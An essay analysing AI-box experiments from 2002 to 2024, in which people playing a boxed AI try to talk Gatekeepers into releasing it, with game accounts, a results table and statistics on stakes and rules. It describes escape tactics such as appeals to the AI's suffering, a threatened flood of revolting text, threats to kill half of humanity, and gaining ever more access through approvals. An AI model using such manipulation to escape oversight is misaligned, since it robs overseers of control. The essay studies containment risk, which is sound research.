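At 16:48 pinkgothic told Tarwedge that the AI would lose if it was still in the box at 19:18, and invited him to point out when that time came, which he agreed to do. Tarwedge released the AI after two hours and 32 minutes, at about 19:20. A minute later he sent pinkgothic a drawn-out swear word and added that he "did not think to check clock".

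Under the terms announced at the start, Tarwedge had already won when he let the AI out. But he had kept talking, so under the usual rule the game counts as a release in overtime.

Pinkgothic's overtime win is less impressive than Yudkowsky's against McFadzean, who talked for about two hours beyond the minimum. Tarwedge had simply forgotten the time. He could have claimed his win by checking the clock, though he could also have lost a few minutes earlier if pinkgothic had typed faster. The post does not list the overrun among its caveats.

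### The caveats in the post

The post groups its doubts under three headings, the first of which is "subjective legitimacy". Within hours of winning, pinkgothic felt like a fraud who must have cheated without knowing it. An outsider with no training in psychology had apparently done what had puzzled LessWrong for years. The feeling passed completely only after Alexandra Surdina, a colleague of pinkgothic's and a LessWrong member, reviewed the session. This caveat barely limits the result, because feeling like a cheat is not evidence of having cheated.

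On "objective legitimacy", Surdina found nothing that would disqualify the win, but the agreed scenario concerned her. Competent engineers presumably build software that works as intended, so the scenario may have nudged Tarwedge towards trusting the AI. She doubted that this had decided the game. She and pinkgothic both concluded that the rules should supply a neutral setting instead of leaving players to agree on one.

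Surdina's point is fair but probably minor, since the scenario also left the AI's friendliness unknown. Tarwedge's sole authority seems more important. During the game pinkgothic kept reminding him that the decision was his. A real keeper could often answer that it was not up to him, but Tarwedge had agreed before the game began that he had every right to decide. The result therefore applies best to a project that leaves the decision to one person.

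The biggest limit on the result appears under the third heading, "applicability". The post does not claim that the argument would work on everyone. People pinkgothic met at a LessWrong gathering in Berlin said that it would not move a pure consequentialist, someone who judges an action only by its results, and pinkgothic agreed. Such a person would weigh one AI's suffering against the risk to everybody else and keep the box shut, but pinkgothic thinks most people do not reason like that.

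This reverses the worry, raised in 2013 in the comments on Tuxedage's post, that LessWrong readers' habit of calculating made them easy to persuade. Tarwedge came closer to the other weakness mentioned there, a reluctance to imprison an innocent being. Calculating protects a keeper against appeals to that reluctance but exposes him to arguments that rely on calculation, so choosing keepers for their way of thinking would not be enough.

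In the post, pinkgothic also credits the win more to chance than to skill, and says that a better player could have made the same case much more strongly. That may be true, but the evidence is one game against one friend. Pinkgothic and Tarwedge both thought that the argument, or the player, would beat most people, but neither had tried the argument on anyone else.

### What readers can check

In a secret game, outsiders have to take the players' word that the Gatekeeper tried to hold out and released the AI knowingly. For this game, they can read the aims and the 0% estimate that Tarwedge gave beforehand, then follow two hours of evasion that would make little sense if he hoped to lose. The log covers much of what Finney had wanted from a public interview, although his opponent asked Tarwedge the questions and readers saw the answers only after the game.

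Readers can also see that the release was voluntary. At first pinkgothic froze and wondered whether Tarwedge had made a typing error, but Tarwedge's private message a minute later removed any doubt, and he then discussed the game as a defeat. Readers can check both the game and the private messages for a bribe or a real threat, and judge whether the AI party stretched any rule. At one point, for instance, the AI cited the contents of two books as "proof" instead of setting out the argument. The rules let the AI party abbreviate like this, though pinkgothic regretted using the word and thought it had made no difference.

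The record has one gap, because only Tarwedge was logging the channel and his computer restarted at about 18:43. The players reconstructed the missing part from memory soon after the game. The decisive argument came after the restart, so some of its recorded wording may differ from what they typed. They had no obvious reason to distort it, but people who know how a conversation ended tend to remember it as leading there.

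A text file also cannot rule out that two friends invented the whole exchange. It would have been a strange thing to invent, though, since it includes a lost log, a missed deadline and an AI party who complains of having botched the best argument. One reader commented that he still did not believe the result. Unlike with the secret games, however, he accepted that it seemed to be a real one, "and that I am confused".

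### "I would never do that"

In 2013, a commenter on Tuxedage's post had argued for secrecy on the grounds that people who can defeat one tactic think they can defeat the tactician. The first comment on pinkgothic's log was the kind of dismissal Yudkowsky had feared. The commenter said that if he were worried about an unfriendly AI, he would never do what Tarwedge had done.

But the same reader found the log very convincing evidence of what would happen to a boxed AI. He thought the AI would only need to be intelligent enough for people to accept it as sentient, not superintelligent, and that somebody would then let it out even if he wouldn't. Another reader drew the same lesson, that people who trust themselves should still worry about everyone else. Yudkowsky had correctly predicted the dismissal, but these readers still saw value in the log.

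The objection fits pinkgothic's earlier concession that the argument would fail against some people. A third reader gave a more specific reason to resist the argument. He found it extremely implausible that even a strong superintelligence would be sentient unless somebody had designed it to be, and he thought a sentient AI was much more likely to be unfriendly. For him, a plea based on suffering would be a reason to keep the box closed. Someone replied that few people think this way, so the person deciding was unlikely to be someone like him.

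That answer is reasonable if nobody chooses the keepers carefully. A careful project could look for people with this reader's views and bar any of them from deciding alone. Even pinkgothic thought that Tarwedge would make a great keeper in real life, where he would have time to step away and consult other people.

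## Other players' games from 2002 to 2024

Yudkowsky, Tuxedage and pinkgothic played the games that people discuss most, but others have played the AI's role since July 2002. Some wrote a full post about a game, others mentioned a result in a single comment, and several gave no date.

### The series of July 2002

Another player reported a series of games to SL4 (message 4935 in the list's archive) in the month that Yudkowsky published his rules. The details come from later accounts on two web forums, which don't include the player's name or the number of games.

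The fuller account comes from a reader's comment under Tuxedage's post about SoundLogic. The reader was recalling a series of experiments by one person, and warned that the memory was "extremely fallible". As the reader remembered it, the player played various kinds of AI against Gatekeepers who probably all came from outside LessWrong. Some of the AIs were completely honest, and a few may have been less intelligent than a human. A fundamentalist Christian woman refused to let the AI out, and past a certain point refused even to discuss it, because she considered the whole field of AI immoral. Everyone else let the AI out, and the unfriendly AIs got out faster on average.

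Another reader replied that message 4935 was probably the source of this memory. The match is plausible but imperfect, because the first reader remembered a blogger and SL4 was a mailing list. LessWrong did not exist in 2002, so the first reader presumably meant that the Gatekeepers were not people who already worried about AI. The first reader also acknowledged that the player might have made up the story.

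The other account is much shorter. In *The AI Box Experiment*, Byzantine Laser described Yudkowsky's first two games to a forum for Eclipse Phase, a science-fiction role-playing game. A member called Arenamontanus replied with a link to the same SL4 message, which he called a sequel "involving some other guy". He thought a second successful player strengthened the case against boxing, since Yudkowsky might have won because he is hard to beat in a discussion even when he is wrong. Arenamontanus's comment supports the claim that the second player got out at least once, but not the claim that nearly everyone let him out.

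If the recollection is right, the player did far better than Yudkowsky or Tuxedage, possibly because of the choice of Gatekeepers. Yudkowsky looked for convinced advocates of keeping an AI in a box, whereas these Gatekeepers may never have thought about why it should stay there. If the player could get out even while playing an AI less intelligent than a human, clever argument was probably not the main cause, and the Gatekeepers may have had no strong reason to refuse.

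The woman's refusal fits poorly with another reader's idea that Christians would pity an innocent prisoner. Perhaps someone who thinks nobody should build an AI would not see freeing it as the remedy. In the Eclipse Phase discussion, a member called remade had guessed that some religious people would resist well, but for a different reason. He thought an AI would have little to offer people satisfied with themselves and with humanity. One remembered refusal is too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

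The rules the player followed are also uncertain. On 6 July Yudkowsky wrote that there had been two experiments so far, so the player's series probably came after Yudkowsky's announcement, unless Yudkowsky had not heard of the series. If it did come later, the player had a published protocol to use, but neither account shows that he used it.

### A win that Tuxedage had missed

Tuxedage told Alexei that only he and Yudkowsky had ever won as the AI, and asked readers to prove him wrong. One reader did, by linking to an older comment about a different player's win under the standard rules. Tuxedage was disappointed that the AI party had not described the game himself, so the Gatekeeper seems to have written the comment. If so, the loser admitted the defeat, as Yudkowsky's protocol recommends.

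The reader who supplied the link knew a surprising amount about the AI party's state of mind. When Tuxedage regretted that the AI party had deleted his account, the reader asked, "Who's to say I'm not the AI player from that experiment?" The reader said the AI party had been quite confident beforehand and had turned out to be overconfident, even though he won. A player who is almost certain of winning can win narrowly and realise that his odds were much worse than he thought.

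The same reader was about 96% confident that at least 0.01% of the world's population, or about 700,000 people in 2013, could win as the AI. The reader thought few of them had heard of the game or had enough reason to play it. This would explain why wins are so rare even if the game is winnable, but the figure is a guess based on a handful of results.

MixedNuts also reported a second win as Gatekeeper in these comments. He asked for more opponents, although his first game had upset him badly. A commenter who read the log of the new game called him "extremely ruthless".

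Somebody asked how a Gatekeeper could be ruthless, and another reader made up an example. Late in a game, the AI says that because of an earlier mistake by the Gatekeeper, it can now kill half of humanity, including everyone the Gatekeeper loves, and will do so unless released within ten minutes. A ruthless Gatekeeper tells it to go ahead. A critic objected that an AI able to kill half of humanity from inside its box isn't really contained. The reply was that the example only assumed an earlier error, such as accepting a cancer vaccine that turns out to be deadly unless the AI helps treat the people who took it. The critic then argued that the Gatekeeper should be equally free to invent precautions, such as teams of experts who examine every proposal without knowing its source.

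### The open logs

Before 2015, several full transcripts were public, but apparently only of games that the Gatekeeper had won. Tuxedage linked to one called "AI Box Log" and recalled at least four or five others. He said that they all ended with the AI in the box, "so they aren't particularly interesting". The AI evidently also stayed in the box in another game with a public transcript, which involved the LessWrong member Polymathwannabe.

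Readers noticed the pattern and suggested reasons for it. A Gatekeeper who has won can boast about it, and he has no method to protect because he mostly refused. An AI party who has won may want to keep his arguments private so he can use them again. A Gatekeeper who has lost may have said things under pressure that he would hate strangers to read.

One LessWrong member found it extraordinary that no Gatekeeper had ever lost in public, and began to wonder whether the AI had ever really won. The complaint was fair at the time, because in every result a sceptic could check, the AI had stayed in the box. But the reasons for secrecy would produce the same pattern even if all the reported releases were genuine, so the missing logs are weak evidence against them. Pinkgothic's game later provided a public log of a Gatekeeper losing.

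### A bureaucratic Gatekeeper

*I played as AI in AI Box, and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss to an anonymous Gatekeeper after two hours and 20 minutes. The AI party had put off a first game for three years for fear of not playing well. The account cites Yudkowsky's rules and mentions no money.

The game probably took place after September 2013, because the author names Tuxedage alongside Yudkowsky as a player to live up to. It must also have taken place between November and March. The post was published at 2:30 p.m. on the American east coast but was stamped 7:30 p.m., apparently in universal time, and the two zones are five hours apart only in winter.

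The Gatekeeper behaved like a government office. When the AI party made a suggestion, the Gatekeeper would reply that the law forbade such a test, or leave to check with a colleague and return with a question. The AI party thought this made everything take three times as long and praised it as a good strategy.

A more experienced player might have used the AI party's control over tests and waiting periods to shorten these delays, but this player spent much of the time on technical details. The Gatekeeper's tactics may therefore have worked mainly because the AI player was a beginner.

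The AI got nearly everything it asked for except its release. By the end it had the medical databases of the 500 top hospitals in the United States, round-the-clock video from people's mobile phones, and nanobots loose in the atmosphere. The AI had designed the nanobots, and the Gatekeeper's engineers had approved them. The AI party admitted that in real life this would be much the same as escaping, but the game still counted as a hold because the Gatekeeper had never agreed to let the AI go.

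Readers argued about whether the nanobots would have been dangerous. One suggested that the AI could have hidden a small flaw in the design, so that the nanobots killed some bacterium an ecosystem depends on. The AI could then have told the Gatekeeper that only it knew how to stop them. Another reader did not believe that an AI could get whatever it liked past its operators, who would have tools for analysing programs and would be suspicious of any design more complicated than its purpose required.

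In this story, the engineers checked the design and passed it. Two people in a chat can't determine whether real engineers would miss such a flaw. The access could still have affected the result, because a threat of this kind, made while there was time left, might have turned a harmless concession into a release. This is the same tactic as the deadly vaccine in the argument about MixedNuts, and a Gatekeeper as ruthless as the one in that example would have refused anyway.

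The Gatekeeper's methods recall a comparison with prisoners that Arenamontanus had passed on from a colleague. Many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but very few talk their way out. Arenamontanus thought this was because a prisoner has to persuade a system with rules, checks and penalties for disloyal guards, not just one person. He saw such systems as a way to make weak individuals collectively stronger. The anonymous Gatekeeper imitated one alone and never reached a decision about release. But the imaginary institution also approved one request after another, and an AI that can get what it needs through a series of approvals may not need a formal release.

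The Gatekeeper found the game uninteresting and wrote no account of it. The AI party soon found another opponent for the following weekend, but it is unclear whether they played or, if they did, who won.

### Michaelos's cautious Gatekeepers

Michaelos played the AI in some informal games in which he left open what would count as getting out. Part of his AI was in pieces without electrical power, and judging by his examples, it asked for things like a repair or a lightbulb. A reader objected that the box was not supposed to be physical.

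Michaelos went back and checked the protocol. Yudkowsky's page mentions sealed hardware, so a physical box is an understandable reading. But Michaelos accepted that a Gatekeeper could have repaired the AI, or even let it help save humanity, and then ruled that it was still in the box.

He imagined that an outside judge might have ruled either way, telling the Gatekeeper that he had lost by letting pieces of an AI out, or telling Michaelos that lying outside a box with no power is not a victory. He hadn't settled the point beforehand because he mainly wanted to get a feel for the situation.

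The question never came up in play, because nobody let out even the unpowered pieces. These Gatekeepers were far stricter than the one who approved the nanobots, although both results count simply as holds. Michaelos attributed the results to the Gatekeepers' caution. He may also not have pressed them very hard, since he was exploring the game more than trying to win it. He didn't say how many games he played, so his results are hard to compare with anyone else's.

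### The bluff that failed

A LessWrong member asked in a thread whether people were still interested in the game, and later played the AI against DaemonicSigil, the first person to volunteer as Gatekeeper, with no money at stake. The AI player had come across the game in *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a collection of Yudkowsky's essays published in 2015, and readers were discussing the method used in this match by early 2024, so the match took place between those dates.

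The AI party reasoned that a Gatekeeper can remind himself that a threat is fictional but cannot reason his way out of disgust. It opened the game by warning DaemonicSigil, the Gatekeeper, that a computer program was about to send him the most revolting text on the internet, line by line for two and a half hours, and would stop only when he let the AI out. The program did not exist. To make it believable, the AI party had told volunteers some weeks earlier that the program still needed work.

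DaemonicSigil replied "Acknowledged." A last warning also failed. The AI party had prepared almost nothing else, continued for a while partly to avoid disappointing him, and then conceded. DaemonicSigil did not need to recognize the bluff, because he was willing to endure whatever followed.

If he had given way, the result would have been open to challenge. The standard rules forbid real threats against the other player, and this one was aimed at the player himself rather than his character. The AI party had worried about the rule and cut a line about psychological damage, but decided afterwards that the line would have been allowed, because a player may lie about having broken the rules. That reading seems too generous, because a threat puts pressure on someone whether or not the person making it can carry it out, and a ban that covered only sincere threats would hardly protect anybody.

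A commenter complained that the method went against the spirit of the experiment, because a real keeper would turn away from the screen and ask someone to shut the machine down. The AI party agreed and said the aim had been to win. The method also required the keeper to read everything the AI sends, which the standard rules do not.

DaemonicSigil guessed that the bluff would work on 15% of LessWrong members and 20% of people in general. If he was right about LessWrong, six more games against different members would have given the AI party a 62% chance of at least one release. The AI party considered this but decided that winning by repetition would not be interesting, and published the method instead.

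### The Gatekeeper who lost to Ra

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* appeared on LessWrong in early 2024. A commenter calls its author Datawitch. Ra, a housemate who had suggested the game and expected to win, played the AI. Datawitch at first thought the game would be a waste of time, because losing to anyone of roughly equal ability seemed impossible.

Datawitch and Ra played over Discord, a chat service, from separate rooms of the same house. They played for no money, because the usual $20 was too little to matter to Datawitch, a well-paid software engineer, and a sum large enough to matter would have been too much for Ra. They did not announce the game publicly beforehand, but Datawitch told a few friends and agreed with Ra to post about it afterwards.

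Datawitch planned to concede any argument from Ra that had no visible flaw but still refuse to let Ra out, dropping out of character if necessary. The rules allow this, and it ought to defeat any argument. But after about four hours Datawitch typed "you are out", then sat with their head on the desk until Ra came and knocked on the door.

Like McFadzean, Datawitch had stayed about two hours longer than necessary, and agreed with a commenter that this had been a mistake.

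Even so, Datawitch was not the sort of opponent Yudkowsky had wanted to refute, having always believed that a real superintelligence would get out. Datawitch wrote that holding firm against Ra would not have changed that view. The release does refute Datawitch's narrower belief that no ordinary person could get out in a couple of hours, which was strong enough that Datawitch had been unable to imagine losing.

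Ra and Datawitch lived together, and knowing Datawitch well may have helped Ra. Datawitch anticipated this doubt, pointing out that an AI could know a keeper just as well if it had read years of the keeper's private chats with friends. The comparison is reasonable for an AI with access to such records, but a carefully boxed AI would not have them.

Some readers did not understand what the game was supposed to show. One pointed out that Datawitch had known that typing three words would not release a dangerous machine. Datawitch agreed that the stakes were lower than in reality, but thought the Gatekeeper's task was also easier, because the Gatekeeper has to hold out for only two hours against a human who can escape only with permission. On this view, a release is weak evidence that a superintelligence could also get itself released, and Datawitch did not claim that the evidence was stronger.

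Another commenter suspected that a Gatekeeper might pretend to give in so that people would take the danger of AI more seriously. He proposed that a trusted person read the chat and answer only two questions: whether the AI party had bribed the Gatekeeper, and whether the Gatekeeper had wanted to spread a message. The suspicion is not absurd, because Datawitch already believed that AI was dangerous. But Datawitch also wrote that the post was not meant as an argument against boxes, and it would be odd for someone who had faked a defeat to discredit boxes to write that.

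The two players kept the conversation secret, at first only because the rules required it. Datawitch later defended the secrecy, having said things in the chat that were too private for LessWrong, and thought the conversation would have gone differently without it. If so, some releases may depend on the Gatekeeper's confidence that nobody else will read the log. An AI whose every word goes to other reviewers would lack this advantage.

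Datawitch, when asked whether the same approach would work a second time, said that it would work faster and that the weakness Ra had found was common. The anonymous Gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage in 2013 believed, in contrast, that reading about Tuxedage's methods had saved him. Perhaps knowing about a method helps more against surprise and haste than against a weakness the Gatekeeper cannot get rid of. Neither player reported a second game against the same opponent, which would have tested their beliefs.

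Losing also made Datawitch somewhat more inclined to believe Ra on other subjects, though being good at this game is, if anything, a reason to be wary of someone.

### Holds in the comments

Several Gatekeepers who had never written about their games mentioned them in the discussion of Ra's win. One had won and wondered whether the published results were biased, because people do not bother to report a win that everybody expects. Another commenter had claimed, in a comment on the account of the bureaucratic game, to be undefeated as Gatekeeper "because I play to win". None of these players named an opponent or said how long the game had lasted.

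Others were confident enough to offer bets. One offered to stake $10,000 against $1,000 from anyone who would play the AI, with a member of LessWrong as referee, and was willing to go up to $100,000 against $10,000. An AI party with better than a one-in-eleven chance of winning would profit on average. The bettor suspected that earlier Gatekeepers had not really cared about winning, which is close to Shulman's theory, and predicted that nobody would accept the bet.

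If nobody did, it would be weak evidence that he was right, because a player who thinks he has a 20% chance of winning may still not want to risk losing $1,000.

One reader suggested a cheaper solution for friends and housemates, who may not mind paying each other. The Gatekeeper could promise to give the money to a charity that neither player likes if the AI is released. This would also have answered the doubt about Alexei's stake.

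Another commenter had played a friend in about 2015 and won easily as Gatekeeper. He thought unspoken norms between friends had protected him, because his friend never used the freedom from ethical limits that the rules give the AI party. He would not play a stranger who had weeks to prepare. He could think of at least three ways such a person might make two more hours in the chat seem worse than losing. But he expected to hold out much longer if the world were really at stake than for "$25 and some internet points".

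## What the tally shows when roles, stakes and rules are compared

Players have left enough detail to compare 19 single games, and all but one have already been mentioned. In the remaining game, the first of a planned series, a LessWrong member played the AI against Normal_Anomaly. The AI party wagered 50 karma, the points that readers add or take away by voting on a post. The AI stayed in the box, but the ending depended on facts in the story that the players had never settled. They agreed to halve the wager to 25, but the AI party invited any reader who found that contemptible to vote the post down to minus 50. The game was played before Tuxedage linked to the post in September 2013.

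The failed bluff against DaemonicSigil can be dated to 2022 because the AI party's account, *Gatekeeper Victory*, appeared on 9 September of that year. The AI party had announced in *ai box experiment are people still interested* that the players would follow the Tuxedage rules and stake no money. The only winning AI party to publish a log was pinkgothic, in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015).

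In the table, "none" under the Gatekeeper's stake means that nobody reported any money the Gatekeeper would lose by letting the AI out.

| Date | AI party | Gatekeeper | Gatekeeper's stake | Rules | Length | Result | Who attests it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Russell | None ($10 handicap) | Secrecy and two-hour minimum only | Unknown | Release | Yudkowsky, SL4 messages |
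| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | McFadzean | None ($20 handicap) | Secrecy and two-hour minimum only | About 4 h | Release | Yudkowsky, SL4 messages |
| 2002–2008 | Yudkowsky | Shulman | Large | Probably standard | Unknown | Release | Both players |
| 2002–2008 | Yudkowsky | Wallace | Large | Standard | Unknown | Hold | Both players |
| 2002–2008 | Yudkowsky | D. Alex | Large | Probably standard | Unknown | Hold | Yudkowsky, Shulman |
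| Before September 2013 | Deleted account | Unnamed | Unknown | Standard | Unknown | Release | Apparently the Gatekeeper |
| Before September 2013 | Unnamed | Normal_Anomaly | None (karma handicap) | Standard | Unknown | Hold | AI party |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | MixedNuts | Unknown | Probably standard | About 6 h | Hold | Both players |
| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | None | Standard | 1 h 20 min | Hold (concession) | Gatekeeper |
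| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $40 | Tuxedage | Unknown | Release | Both players, log reader |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $450 | Tuxedage, amended | 2 h 30 min | Hold | Both players |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | First anonymous | $450 | Tuxedage | 5 h | Hold | Both players, log reader |
| September 2013 or later | Unnamed | MixedNuts | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Hold | Gatekeeper, log reader |
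| October 2013 | Tuxedage | DEA7TH | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Release | AI party |
| Late 2013 | Tuxedage | Second anonymous | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Release | AI party |
| After September 2013 | Unnamed | Anonymous "bureaucrat" | None | Standard | 2 h 20 min | Hold | AI party |
| Spring 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | None | Tuxedage | 2 h 32 min | Release | Public log |
| 2022 | Unnamed | DaemonicSigil | None | Tuxedage | Unknown | Hold (concession) | AI party |
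| Early 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | None | Standard | About 4 h | Release | Gatekeeper |

The tally omits a few groups of games because nobody recorded how many there were or who played. These include the July 2002 series on SL4, Michaelos's informal games, most of the open logs and the wins that Gatekeepers mentioned only in passing.

### The release rate and its uncertainty

Gatekeepers let Yudkowsky out in three of his five games and let Tuxedage out in three of his six, a combined six of 11, or 55%. The other AI parties in the table got out in three of eight games, so the overall count is nine of 19, or 47%.

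Eleven games are too few to estimate the underlying release rate precisely. For six releases in 11 games, the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 83%. The method used to calculate it would capture the true rate at least 95% of the time if people repeated the whole series many times. A series of 11 games would produce six or more releases only 2.5% of the time at a true rate of 23%, and six or fewer equally rarely at 83%. Any rate in between is reasonably compatible with the results.

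The result doesn't depend much on the most doubtful game, Tuxedage's last win, for which the only evidence is a brief note. Without it, the two men have five releases in ten games, with an interval of about 19% to 81%. The interval for all 19 games is 24% to 71%.

These intervals are too narrow because the calculation assumes that every game has the same chance of a release and that no game affects another, and neither is true. McFadzean probably knew that Russell had let the AI out. Tuxedage was overconfident in his game with Alexei because he had beaten SoundLogic, and the first anonymous opponent Tuxedage played had studied his earlier write-ups.

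Players also decided when to stop. Yudkowsky quit after two losses, partly because of them. If he had quit after beating Shulman, he would have had three releases in three games, and the same calculation would have given an interval of 29% to 100%.

### Testing the explanation by stakes

If Shulman is right that a Gatekeeper with a real outside motive will refuse, releases should be rarer when the Gatekeeper has a lot of money at stake. Fisher's exact test can check this with very few games. It calculates how often chance alone would divide the releases between high-stakes and low-stakes games at least as unevenly as observed if the stake made no difference.

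In his five games, Yudkowsky got out in both games without a Gatekeeper's stake and in one of the three with a large one. If the stake made no difference, his three releases were equally likely to fall on any of the ten possible combinations of three games. Three of those combinations include both games without a stake, one for each large-stake game where the third release could have happened. The probability of him getting out in both games without a stake is therefore 0.30. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05 before they take a difference seriously.

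Five games divided like this could not have reached that threshold. Even if Shulman had also refused, leaving two releases in games without a stake and none in games with one, the probability would have been 1/10.

Three of Tuxedage's games have known stakes, and including them makes the pattern look stronger. SoundLogic staked $40 and let the AI out, while Alexei and the first anonymous Gatekeeper each staked $450 and refused. With these games included, the AI was released in all three games played for $40 or less and in one of the five played for hundreds of dollars or more. There are 70 ways to pick four releases from eight games, and five of them include all three low-stakes games, so the probability of this result if stakes made no difference is 5/70, or 0.07. Anyone who did not predict the direction in advance should also count results just as lopsided the other way, which doubles the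 figure to 0.14.

Shulman already knew Yudkowsky's five results when he proposed his theory, so those games can hardly confirm it. The three later games are a fairer test, though a very small one. The only release among them came in the one low-stakes game, which would happen by chance a third of the time.

The stakes in Tuxedage's other three games are unknown. MixedNuts probably played for little or nothing. He spoke of bragging rights, and after the SoundLogic game Tuxedage wrote that money was a better motivator than he had initially assumed, which suggests he had not played for money before. The stakes in the two late wins are harder to guess. Tuxedage was then asking for $3,000 a game plus another $3,000 if he won. If anyone paid that, his last two wins were for his largest stakes, and they count heavily against the theory.

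| Assumption | Releases at low stakes | Releases at high stakes | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known stakes only | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 0.07 |
| MixedNuts low | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 0.17 |
| MixedNuts low, second anonymous high | 3 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 0.26 |
| MixedNuts low, DEA7TH and second anonymous high | 3 of 4 | 3 of 7 | 0.35 |
| All three low | 5 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 0.07 |

Games run by other people also weaken the pattern. In six more games in the table, nobody reported a Gatekeeper's stake, and Gatekeepers let the AI out in only two of them, so a Gatekeeper with no money at stake is evidently still quite likely to refuse. Counting these six as low-stakes games and adding them to the eight games with known stakes from Yudkowsky and Tuxedage gives five releases in nine games at low stakes, against one in five at high stakes, and the probability rises to 0.24.

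Shulman could accept all this, since these counts don't measure how much a Gatekeeper wants to win.

### What else changed when the stakes rose

Even a much lower probability would not show that money made the Gatekeepers refuse, because several other things changed along with it.

The order of the games is the most awkward complication. Yudkowsky and Tuxedage each won a game for low stakes first and played for serious money afterwards. By then their opponents could know more about them. Shulman says Yudkowsky had also become overconfident, and Tuxedage says the same of himself. The idea that gatekeepers refuse in later games fits the eight games with known stakes nearly as well as the idea that they refuse when they have money at stake. Tuxedage's last two wins count against the first explanation, but we can't tell whether they count against the second until somebody reveals the stakes.

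The players and rules changed too. Yudkowsky or Tuxedage played the AI in every game with a stake in the hundreds or more, so nobody knows how a large stake would affect a game with anyone else in that role. Yudkowsky's two games without a stake came before he published the standard rules, and his three for large sums apparently came after. Alexei had a large stake and the power to decide the facts of the story, and he thought he would have lost without that power.

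Tuxedage's high price also attracted two Gatekeepers who were nearly certain they would win. Perhaps the money made them hold out, or perhaps the people willing to risk it would have held out anyway.

The games also differed in how long the Gatekeeper stayed in the chat. The length is known for only three of the nine releases, and in all three the Gatekeeper gave way after the agreed minimum time had passed. McFadzean and Datawitch had each stayed about two hours past the minimum, and Tarwedge two minutes. Alexei, who had a large stake, left exactly when the minimum time was up.

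These games don't establish that staying longer makes Gatekeepers lose. The first anonymous Gatekeeper talked for five hours and MixedNuts for about six, and both refused to release the AI. The comparison is also biased, because a Gatekeeper who leaves as soon as the minimum time is up has by definition held out, so only longer games can end in a late release. Some Gatekeepers may also have stayed because they already found the AI's case persuasive.

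One AI party could separate the effect of the stake from other factors by recruiting eight similar Gatekeepers and randomly choosing four to have money at stake. If all four without a stake let the AI out and all four with one refused, the probability of that result by chance would be 1 in 70, or 0.014. Detecting a weaker effect would take more games. Even eight would be a lot to ask of a player, given how Yudkowsky and Tuxedage felt after two losses in a row.

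### What the Gatekeepers believed beforehand

Yudkowsky designed the game for people who were sure they could not lose, so it matters whether such people do in fact hold out better than others. Seven Gatekeepers left some record of what they expected:

| Gatekeeper | Expected chance of losing to this opponent | Expected chance of losing to a superhuman AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McFadzean | Ruled it out | Could not imagine it | Release |
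| SoundLogic | 10% | 30% | Release |
| Alexei | 2% | 99% | Hold |
| First anonymous | Under 1% | 50% | Hold |
| DEA7TH | "Very low" | Not given | Release |
| Tarwedge | 0% | 25% | Release |
| Datawitch | Could not imagine it | Expected to lose | Release |

McFadzean's answers come from Yudkowsky's recollection in *shut up and do the impossible*. McFadzean first said he was convinced that nothing Yudkowsky said could make him open the box. When Yudkowsky asked whether a transhuman AI could, McFadzean thought seriously before saying he could not imagine that either. Datawitch described these beliefs only after losing. DEA7TH's estimate was for a very competent human, not for Tuxedage in particular.

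The estimates for the actual opponent hardly distinguish the people who lost from those who won. Of those who gave a figure, Tarwedge was the most confident and SoundLogic the least, and both let the AI out. The two who kept it in gave figures between theirs. Confidence before the game seems to be a very poor predictor of the result, at least among people who are nearly all confident.

The other column shows more of a pattern. All three Gatekeepers who expected to hold out against a superhuman AI gave way to a human. Of the three who thought they had no better than an even chance against such an AI, only Datawitch gave way. The pattern may be real, since a person who takes the danger seriously could prepare more carefully. But chance would produce a split like this one time in five, and the two who refused were also the two who had staked $450.

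One reader of Tuxedage's post suggested a different predictor. He thought that people who did not understand how a Gatekeeper could lose were especially likely to lose, and that someone who understood how, and knew why it would not work on him, might be safe. McFadzean, SoundLogic and Datawitch fit the first prediction, and the anonymous Gatekeeper who recognised Tuxedage's method just in time fits the second fairly well. Alexei is an exception, because he could not imagine a persuasive argument either but still refused to let the AI out.

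Yudkowsky's policy of accepting only Gatekeepers who could not imagine losing makes the idea harder to test, because it leaves almost no others to compare them with.

### Which side the rules favoured

The 2002 agreement left the Gatekeeper the most freedom, but both Gatekeepers who played under it let the AI out. The AI got out in three of the nine games that used, or probably used, the standard rules. It got out in two of the four games under the Tuxedage rules, which were meant to help it slightly. It failed in the one game with Alexei's amendment, which helped the Gatekeeper considerably. The AI got out in two of the remaining three games, whose rules are unknown.

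If the rules mattered a great deal, the AI should have done best under the Tuxedage rules and worst in 2002. The results don't show this pattern, but with so few games, a real effect could easily fail to appear. Yudkowsky's opponents in 2002 had no published list of moves and perhaps never thought of stalling, so the rule that permitted it may not have helped them.

The Tuxedage rules also make results harder to add up. Readers discussing the game against DaemonicSigil noticed that a Gatekeeper who leaves early apparently forfeits, so an AI party could win without being let out. One reader objected that such a win would show only that an unpleasant person can drive others away. Another thought the penalty made sense when money was at stake, since a Gatekeeper could otherwise collect it by leaving at once, but preferred to call the game a draw. None of the four games ended this way, but such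 an ending should not count as a release, whatever the players agree to call it.

### The games nobody counted

The release rate depends as much on the games missing from the table as on those in it. Yudkowsky and Tuxedage both reported losses they could have kept quiet, so their records are probably close to complete. But neither those records nor the table as a whole is a reliable guide to how the game usually ends.

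| Unreported games added | Yudkowsky and Tuxedage | All 19 games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 11 (55%) | 9 of 19 (47%) |
| 10 holds | 6 of 21 (29%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| 40 holds | 6 of 51 (12%) | 9 of 59 (15%) |
| 40 holds and 5 releases | 11 of 56 (20%) | 14 of 64 (22%) |

Players' accounts support the estimate of ten extra holds. SoundLogic had won every game he played as Gatekeeper before he met Tuxedage. At least two Gatekeepers refused to let Michaelos out, and Tuxedage remembered four or five open logs besides the one he linked to, all from games that ended in holds. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI Box, and it was generally frustrating* claimed to be undefeated as Gatekeeper, and two of the people who discussed Datawitch's defeat had each won a game. Some of these games may overlap, but together they come to about ten.

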